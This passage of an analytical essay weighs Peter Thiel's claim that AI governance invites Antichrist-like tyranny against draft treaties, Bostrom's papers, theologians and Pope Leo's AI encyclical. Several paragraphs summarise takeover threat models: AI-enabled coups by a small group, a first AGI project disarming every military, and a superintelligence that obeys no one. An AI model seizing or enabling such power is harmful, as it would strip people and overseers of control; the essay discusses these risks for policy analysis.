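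A country could not escape the ban by refusing to join. Members would normally deny it AI chips, and any member with credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence could attack its data centres. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. The treaty would have no end date. The draft forbids annexation and regime change and has the council review each attack, but the review may come after the attack, and a powerful state could use a false alarm as a pretext for attacking.

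The treaty would be an unusually forceful kind of global governance, but it would not create a one-world state. A dissident could still flee from one country to another, but an AI researcher would have no country in which to continue forbidden work. On this one subject, the treaty would impose the kind of inescapable rule that Thiel fears from a world government.

Scher and colleagues would give control to a council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The two must agree on anything new, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. Neither could easily use the council to rule the other, which is a safeguard against a single world ruler. But the arrangement would give other countries much less say than the website's draft, where a council of 15 decides most matters by majority.

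Both drafts also let the agency's powers grow. Its director could immediately lower the 16-chip limit or forbid more research for 30 days, and the council could then keep the change. A worried council could move the limit step by step towards ordinary computers without a new treaty. Thiel's third premise is that governance strong enough to work becomes a lasting tyranny, and this is a more specific mechanism for it than anything in his account of tax treaties and bank reporting. But inspecting private houses is still far from a dictatorship that nobody can remove, and the drafts leave elections, opposition parties and national police forces in place.

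### Bostrom's later papers

The second premise describes Bostrom poorly. Two months before Thiel told his audience that Bostrom and others "argue for world government to stop science", Bostrom (2025) had proposed something much closer to ordinary capitalism in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He suggests that one or more companies with shareholders all over the world should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The companies would follow the regulations of the country where they are based, and its government would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with a very high level of conviction.

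One of Bostrom's reasons is that he distrusts concentrated state power. He is not certain that a national AGI project would remain under democratic control, and notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military force, which might make coups easier. He also calculates that giving every American an equal stake in a nationalised project, and foreigners none, would distribute ownership across the world more unequally than the stock market does. Thiel might still dislike parts of the model. It leaves room for international safety agreements, and in one variant the government helps a single company pull ahead by holding back its competitors.

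Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further and argues against a long ban. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that worked as intended would extend this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who permanently kept a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

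When he assumes that safety improves with time, the best course in many of his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. These results depend heavily on counting only people who already exist. The paper leaves out future generations, whose loss is why most writers on existential risk consider extinction so important. In a note to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasised that choosing the best timing overall would require weighing other important factors.

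Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could go wrong, several of which resemble Thiel's arguments. Enforcing it might require "a strong control apparatus" that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. A temporary international ban might become permanent, because there would be no place left where development could continue. Bostrom also warns that without tight enforcement, the work would go on in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Thiel had placed Bostrom among the legionnaires of the Antichrist, but by 2026 Bostrom was under attack from the safety side for wanting to go too fast. The AI-risk writer Olle Haggstrom called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent".

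### Tyranny with and without regulation

Other writers were already worried about the danger Thiel describes, at least in secular terms, when he told Robinson in 2024 that people should worry more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom co-edited, includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan called "The Totalitarian Threat". More recent writers have concentrated on a way tyranny could arise without any treaty or regulator.

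Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a report on AI-enabled coups subtitled *How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. Its essay *AGI and World Government* describes the danger from the first project to build superintelligence, which might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The essay presents this as speculation, but if AI progress is fast enough to make it possible, the developers would decide what happened next, including whether to give any power back. Douthat raised a more modest form of the same worry when he asked about Palantir.

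Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project with a monopoly on AGI, partly to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. It is debatable whether a monopoly is a good way to prevent concentrated power, since whoever captured it would have no rival. Still, the proposal shows that a person can want global governance because they fear tyranny, a possibility that Thiel's argument doesn't account for.

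Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison in defence of their treaty. They admit that it "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but think the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This argument is weaker coming from MIRI, whose researchers think a superintelligence built with present methods is unlikely to obey anyone, and nobody can rule the world with one that doesn't obey. The less likely obedience is, the more the danger of the present course is extinction rather than dictatorship. The comparison works better for readers who expect alignment to succeed, or who fear what rulers could do with surveillance and police systems well short of superintelligence.

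None of this refutes the third premise, because a treaty might produce tyranny even if the absence of one might too. But it means Thiel needs evidence that governance would make lasting tyranny more likely than it would be without governance. So far he has compared the treaty with a world in which nobody uses AI to seize power.

### The best case for Thiel

"Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world", a reply to Bostrom's 2019 paper, makes the strongest secular argument for Thiel's side. Bostrom had asked what powers a government would need to prevent catastrophe. The essay questions whether a government with those powers would use them for that purpose. A ruling group could enrich itself while letting terrible risks build up, and every ambitious faction would compete to capture a state that controlled the planet. Special interests have already captured every existing government to some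 extent.

The essay then argues that a global surveillance state would look for dangerous inventions instead of suppressing them. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and killer drones would help it stay in power, and it would have a strong reason to prevent others from developing defences. If so, giving up freedom for safety would be a mistake even for people who care only about safety.

This objection is powerful against the worldwide policing that Bostrom described in 2019. It is weaker, but still has some force, against an inspection agency that has no army and is backed by separate states. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks on chips that armies and intelligence agencies use, because states might otherwise refuse to take part. This concession is sensible, but it gives the most lenient treatment to the institutions best placed to abuse AI.

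Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes many of Thiel's arguments without the religion in her essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI". Dynamists prefer open-ended experiment to central control. As her title indicates, Toner wants to combine that preference with safety, which is the kind of third way Thiel has hoped for.

Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him on different grounds. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* argues that old religious texts supply models for thinking about new dangers, and that Thiel deserves a hearing because he spotted important companies and politicians early. But investing early in Facebook does little to qualify someone to judge arms control. Lonsdale is more persuasive on Thiel's warning that the restrainer can itself become the tyrant. He wants people to confront the dangers directly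 while resisting the claim that only "a single planetary regime" can save them, a position that a supporter of a limited treaty between independent states could share.

### Weighing the two dangers

All these arguments concern how much governance would change each risk. An example with invented numbers shows why the amounts matter. Suppose that without governance the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of lasting tyranny is 1 per cent, and that governance cuts the first to 4 per cent and raises the second to 5 per cent. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the tyranny as a loss of *k*, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.01*k* without governance and 0.04 + 0.05*k* with it. Governance is better when 0.04*k* is less than 0.06, so *k* must be less than 1.5.

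A person who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should therefore accept governance, because it lowers the expected loss from 0.11 to 0.09. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe should refuse, because governance then raises the expected loss from 0.12 to 0.14. Reasonable people could take either view, since tyranny leaves people alive, some of them perhaps with tolerable lives, but could also cause so much suffering that extinction would be better.

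Small changes in the other numbers can matter just as much. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of lasting tyranny | Governance is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% falls to 4% | 1% rises to 5% | tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad |
| A treaty that many countries evade | 10% falls to 8% | 1% rises to 5% | tyranny is less than half as bad |
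| A treaty with good safeguards | 10% falls to 4% | 1% rises to 2% | tyranny is less than 6 times as bad |
| A treaty that also prevents an AI-enabled coup | 10% falls to 4% | 5% falls to 3% | always |
| The outlook of someone as gloomy as Yudkowsky | 95% falls to 50% | 1% rises to 5% | tyranny is less than about 11 times as bad |

The last case helps explain why Yudkowsky and Thiel don't address each other's arguments. For someone who expects almost certain extinction, even a considerable risk of tyranny is worth taking. Thiel gives no figures, so nobody can tell which row is closest to his view. The calculations also leave out his fifth premise, that AI is the only large source of progress left. The benefits lost by slowing AI would count against governance in every row, by an amount that depends on how good one expects AI to be.

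Thiel's fourth premise, that people who spread the fear help bring about tyranny, doesn't affect these sums unless it changes the probabilities. Even if the premise is true, the warnings could still be correct. The Reichstag fire of February 1933 was real, even though Hitler's government used it to justify suspending civil liberties.

If a tyrant would warn of danger from AI whether or not it existed, his warning is no evidence either way, and one has to ask people who would not gain power from it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most such researchers have more to gain from enthusiasm about AI than from a ban on it. They may be wrong, but a critic would need evidence about AI to show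 that. The critic should also discount reassurances from people who invest in AI, because they, like the tyrant, stand to gain from being believed.

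## The essays, the Rome lectures and the events of 2026

In the autumn of 2025 Thiel also began to publish his theory. He and a friend, Sam Wolfe, have written two essays for *First Things*, an American religious magazine with many conservative Catholic readers. Both are works of literary and historical interpretation and contain very little argument against AI regulation.

### The two essays

In *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025), Thiel and Wolfe ask whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist". They begin with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which they think Bacon hid a dream of abolishing God. They then turn to Jonathan Swift, the comics writer Alan Moore and the manga artist Eiichiro Oda.

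These are good choices for someone worried about who controls knowledge. Bacon's island has a college of researchers who decide which inventions to publish and keep some secret even from the state. In Oda's *One Piece*, pirates fight a World Government that has ruled for 800 years and forbids anyone to study the age before it. Moore's *Watchmen* comes closest to Thiel's theory. Its villain, Ozymandias, stages a fake alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, so that the United States and the Soviet Union will unite against the aliens instead of fighting a nuclear war. He wins peace by frightening people, as Thiel expects the Antichrist to do. Unlike Ozymandias, though, people who warn about AI have not invented the threat if, as Thiel grants, the danger is real.

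The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, came out in July 2026. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it until he had resigned. Their evidence includes his early book on St Bonaventure, his praise for a cardinal who preached to the Vatican about Solovyov's Antichrist, and a 2015 letter in which he wrote that the Antichrist's power was expanding. They call the theory that Benedict suspected Pope Francis of being the Antichrist "tempting", but settle on Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had been Benedict's colleague at Tübingen, the university that gave Solovyov's Antichrist an honorary doctorate.

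Thiel and Wolfe object to Küng's "World Ethos", a plan for the world's religions to agree on a common morality, without which he thought there could be no peace among nations. They compare it with the Antichrist's promise of "peace and safety". The comparison adds to Thiel's argument the possibility that the world could become uniform by agreement, without a government to force it. It does little to support his third premise, that governance strong enough to work becomes a lasting tyranny, because the World Ethos has no inspectors or police and anyone may ignore it.

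AI appears once in the essay, in a list of dangers that young people fear, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and falling populations. Thiel and Wolfe name no AI regulator. They write that the idea of an Antichrist "scribbling away in a university somewhere feels antiquated and silly", which is odd because Thiel had recently counted Bostrom, an Oxford professor for many years, among the Antichrist's legionnaires.

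In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that the Antichrist of the essay builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses fear of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. That is a reasonable summary of what Thiel said in San Francisco, but it isn't in the essay. According to a note under the article, Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool, though this doesn't establish how the mistake happened.

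Benedict is also an awkward ally for an opponent of global governance. In *Caritas in Veritate*, a 2009 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), he called for "a true world political authority" to manage the world economy, bring about disarmament and protect the environment. He wanted this authority to be bound by law and to leave to smaller communities whatever they could do for themselves. Even so, he was asking for more than most AI safety writers do. Thiel and Wolfe quote another of Benedict's encyclicals but leave this one out. They could reply that Benedict concealed his real opinions, but a reader who puts his hints above his published teaching could attribute almost any view to him.

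### Rome and the theologians

Between the two essays, Thiel took his lectures to Rome for a private series planned to last four days from 15 March 2026. One of the organisers was a cultural association with ties to the Italian far right, according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). The other was the Cluny Institute, based at the Catholic University of America. The Catholic University said it was not a sponsor, and the Roman university where Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis denied being the host (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). Little of what Thiel said in Rome is public. In the second essay he recalls telling his audience that anyone who listened to Benedict would hear him whisper, and then shout, that the world was ending.

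Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, answered that Thiel was "above all a political theologian" who had radicalised Western ideas of individuality, progress and competition. *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, objected that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". It also accused him of wanting an elite "superplutocracy" to replace democracy. That accusation goes further than the leaked San Francisco lectures, in which Thiel declined to prescribe anything.

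*Avvenire*'s first objection is the better one. If every limit on technology serves the Antichrist, a Christian has no way to tell a good rule from a bad one. Lichtenberg similarly complains that Thiel's language closes the debate. He also recalls how Solovyov's story ends. The Antichrist has offered each branch of Christianity what it most wants, and an old monk exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, which he can't answer. Solovyov's test is whether a ruler puts himself in Christ's place, and a treaty that limits computer chips does not require worship. Thiel might reply that the treaty only prepares the way, but then he would need to say which treaties do.

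Theologians have also objected to Thiel's use of the katechon, Paul's unnamed restrainer, for states and powers. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and Girard scholar, had already examined the idea in *Hobbes and the Katéchon* (1995). He connected the restrainer with Hobbes's Leviathan, a state that holds down violence by threatening more of it, and saw this as a survival of the sacrificial religion that Girard thought the Gospels had exposed. *Corrupting the Katechon*, by the Canadian theologian Douglas Farrow, replies directly to the first essay and includes a part called "The Tech Bro as Katechon". Farrow counts Thiel among those who misconstrue Paul, and mocks the modern assumption that moving on always means making progress.

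Thiel suggested in San Francisco that large private fortunes might help restrain the Antichrist, but he has long warned that a restrainer can become a tyrant. By his own reasoning, a billionaire with a surveillance company needs watching as much as an inspection agency does.

### "Peace and safety"

Thiel and Wolfe call "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan as if nobody disputed it. In 1 Thessalonians 5, Paul writes that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, so his readers should stay awake and sober while others say "peace and safety". Commentators usually take the phrase to describe people who are unprepared because they wrongly think nothing is the matter. Thiel's Antichrist does almost the opposite, since he constantly talks about Armageddon.

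Some scholars think the verse echoes a political slogan. Jeffrey Weima argued in a 2012 article that Paul was echoing Roman propaganda, which promised peace and security to the peoples of the empire. Joel White replied a year later that the evidence for a Roman slogan combining the two words is weak. Weima's reading helps Thiel somewhat, because it attributes the words to an empire. But the emperors were boasting that they had already brought peace, not warning of a catastrophe that only they could prevent.

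On either reading, the verse suits a critic of the AI industry at least as well as it suits Thiel. Like Jeremiah's rebuke to the false prophets, it would apply to people who say that AI is under control, not to Yudkowsky, who offers no such reassurance. Thiel could answer that people are complacent about tyranny and would fail to notice the growth of a world state. That is a fair use of the verse, but Paul doesn't say which danger his readers will overlook, so the verse can't be used to show whether AI or world government is the greater danger.

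### Thiel and Pope Leo

Leo XIV, the first American pope, has become Thiel's most prominent opponent on AI. Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter in Leo's support, claimed in *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* (2025) that Thiel had named Leo as a possible Antichrist in San Francisco. The quotations reporters have published are milder. Thiel called Leo a "woke American pope" at one lecture, according to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Challenges Pope With Secret Antichrist Meetings Near Vatican*.

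In May 2026 Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about AI. In it he asks governments to set binding limits on the technology, above all in war, according to Hale's *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (2026). Leo wrote that AI must be "disarmed" and a small group should not be left to control it. He also called for tighter international rules, according to *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

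This is the opposite of Thiel's position on governance, but both men fear a push towards uniformity that could lead to tyranny. Leo compares the development of AI to the Tower of Babel, which people built with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". According to a summary quoted in *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent* (Nolan, 2026), the encyclical treats the pursuit of uniformity as sterile and open to tyrannical abuse. Leo thinks the pressure towards uniformity comes from the technology and the few who control it, and wants states to cooperate against it, whereas Thiel expects the pressure to come from that cooperation.

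Thiel responded to the encyclical at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June by joking that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", and the audience laughed, according to *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV*. He made the point more carefully on a German podcast released on 24 September, arguing that the encyclical helped China because China's rulers would ignore the pope while some Americans might listen. He denied calling Leo an agent but said the pope was "at least acting as a useful idiot", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*.

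This is a respectable argument against a country restraining itself alone, but the concern that China will escape regulation is quite different from the Antichrist argument's concern that nobody will. The usual answer to the worry about China is an agreement that binds China too, with inspectors to check compliance, which is exactly the kind of global governance Thiel fears. He can consistently reject both unilateral restraint and a global agreement, on the grounds that the first leads to defeat and the second to tyranny. But that leaves him no form of restraint to recommend for a technology whose dangers he says are real.

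Days later he was in Nashville for another four lectures. Smiley (2026) recalls in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that guards confiscated pens, Bibles and make-up at the door. Motycka reported in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the Nashville Scene had full recordings less than an hour after the first lecture ended. Thiel now said that Leo had taken up AI because it was a popular way to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals, and that Barack Obama opposed it because the Democrats had no other ideas. According to Tuddenham, he also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", a remark that, like those about Leo and Obama, does not address whether AI is dangerous.

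In the third lecture, on 12 October, Thiel returned to his old argument that fear of science since the atomic bomb had caused stagnation. In VisuNews's hostile account, *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (2026), he blamed people like Yudkowsky for crippling progress in AI and other technologies. He also held out a handful of cash to show what financial freedom means, and said the Antichrist would want strict control of the world's money. He still did not name an Antichrist. In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka concluded that after some six hours of lectures Thiel had not delivered what he promised.

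### The premises and the events of 2026

Thiel's first premise is that the dangers of AI are real enough to fear, and in 2026 leaders of AI companies gave it some support. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Amodei and Altman had also signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their opinions do not settle how likely a catastrophe is, but they come from people who profit from the technology. If asking people to slow AI makes someone a legionnaire of the Antichrist, the label also applies to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

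The second premise, that global governance is the usual remedy, has mixed support. Leo's encyclical fits this premise, and governments had begun to talk before he wrote it. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These talks suggest that China will at least discuss restraint, which Thiel's remark about the pope leaves out. They don't show that China would keep an agreement, and a promise about nuclear weapons commits a country to much less than letting inspectors into its data centres would.

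Amodei's proposal fits the premise less well, because he addressed it to the industry. People who want to slow AI do not always start by asking for a world authority. But competing companies have strong reasons to break a voluntary promise, and someone who thinks the world needs years of delay may conclude that only governments can provide it.

Nothing that happened in 2026 tested the third premise, because no state accepted governance strong enough to become a tyranny. The United States, which Thiel calls the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, moved away from such governance at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Hale recalls that Vance told governments at a summit in Paris the next month that the danger was excessive regulation, not the technology itself. A one-world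 state is hard to imagine while the most powerful country takes that view. Thiel could fairly reply that governments change their policies, and that a serious accident might change this one's.

Public opinion bears on the fourth premise, that people who spread the fear help bring about tyranny. Douthat objected in 2025 that nobody would submit to a ruler who promised safety from AI unless there was first a burst of alarming progress. In the autumn of 2026, Thiel told his Nashville audience that AI was "politically unpopular", a remark Tuddenham quoted.

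If he is right, Douthat's objection is somewhat weaker, because an ambitious politician could find an audience for a promise of safety. But people can dislike AI without wanting a world government, and we can't tell from its unpopularity who caused it. People may have listened to Yudkowsky, or they may have watched what AI was doing. By Thiel's own account, Obama and Leo look like followers of public opinion, since he accused them of exploiting an unpopularity that already existed.

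The fifth premise, that stagnation is dangerous and AI is the only large source of progress left, is hard to reconcile with Thiel's estimate that AI is about as big as the early internet. That estimate became harder to defend in July 2025, a month after the Douthat interview, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. These results also show that Yudkowsky hasn't crippled AI.

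Thiel's comparison of AI to the internet of the late 1990s seems to underrate what AI can do, since that internet could not solve mathematical problems. The comparison is easier to defend as an estimate of economic growth. Thiel guessed that the internet had added about 1 per cent a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), forecast that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over a whole decade. He based this on the tasks AI seemed likely to take over, and faster progress since then could make his forecast too low.

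The gap between what AI can do and what it adds to the economy may be a delay, since businesses often take years to make good use of an invention. The gap also fits Thiel's remark to Douthat that the world already had plenty of clever people and was stuck for other reasons. A mathematician needs no licence or clinical trial for a proof, but a company with a new drug or reactor needs both money and permission. If those needs are holding progress back, faster AI will not remove them, and an agreement to slow AI would sacrifice less progress than Thiel supposes, though it would sacrifice far more if the main obstacle is a lack of cleverness.
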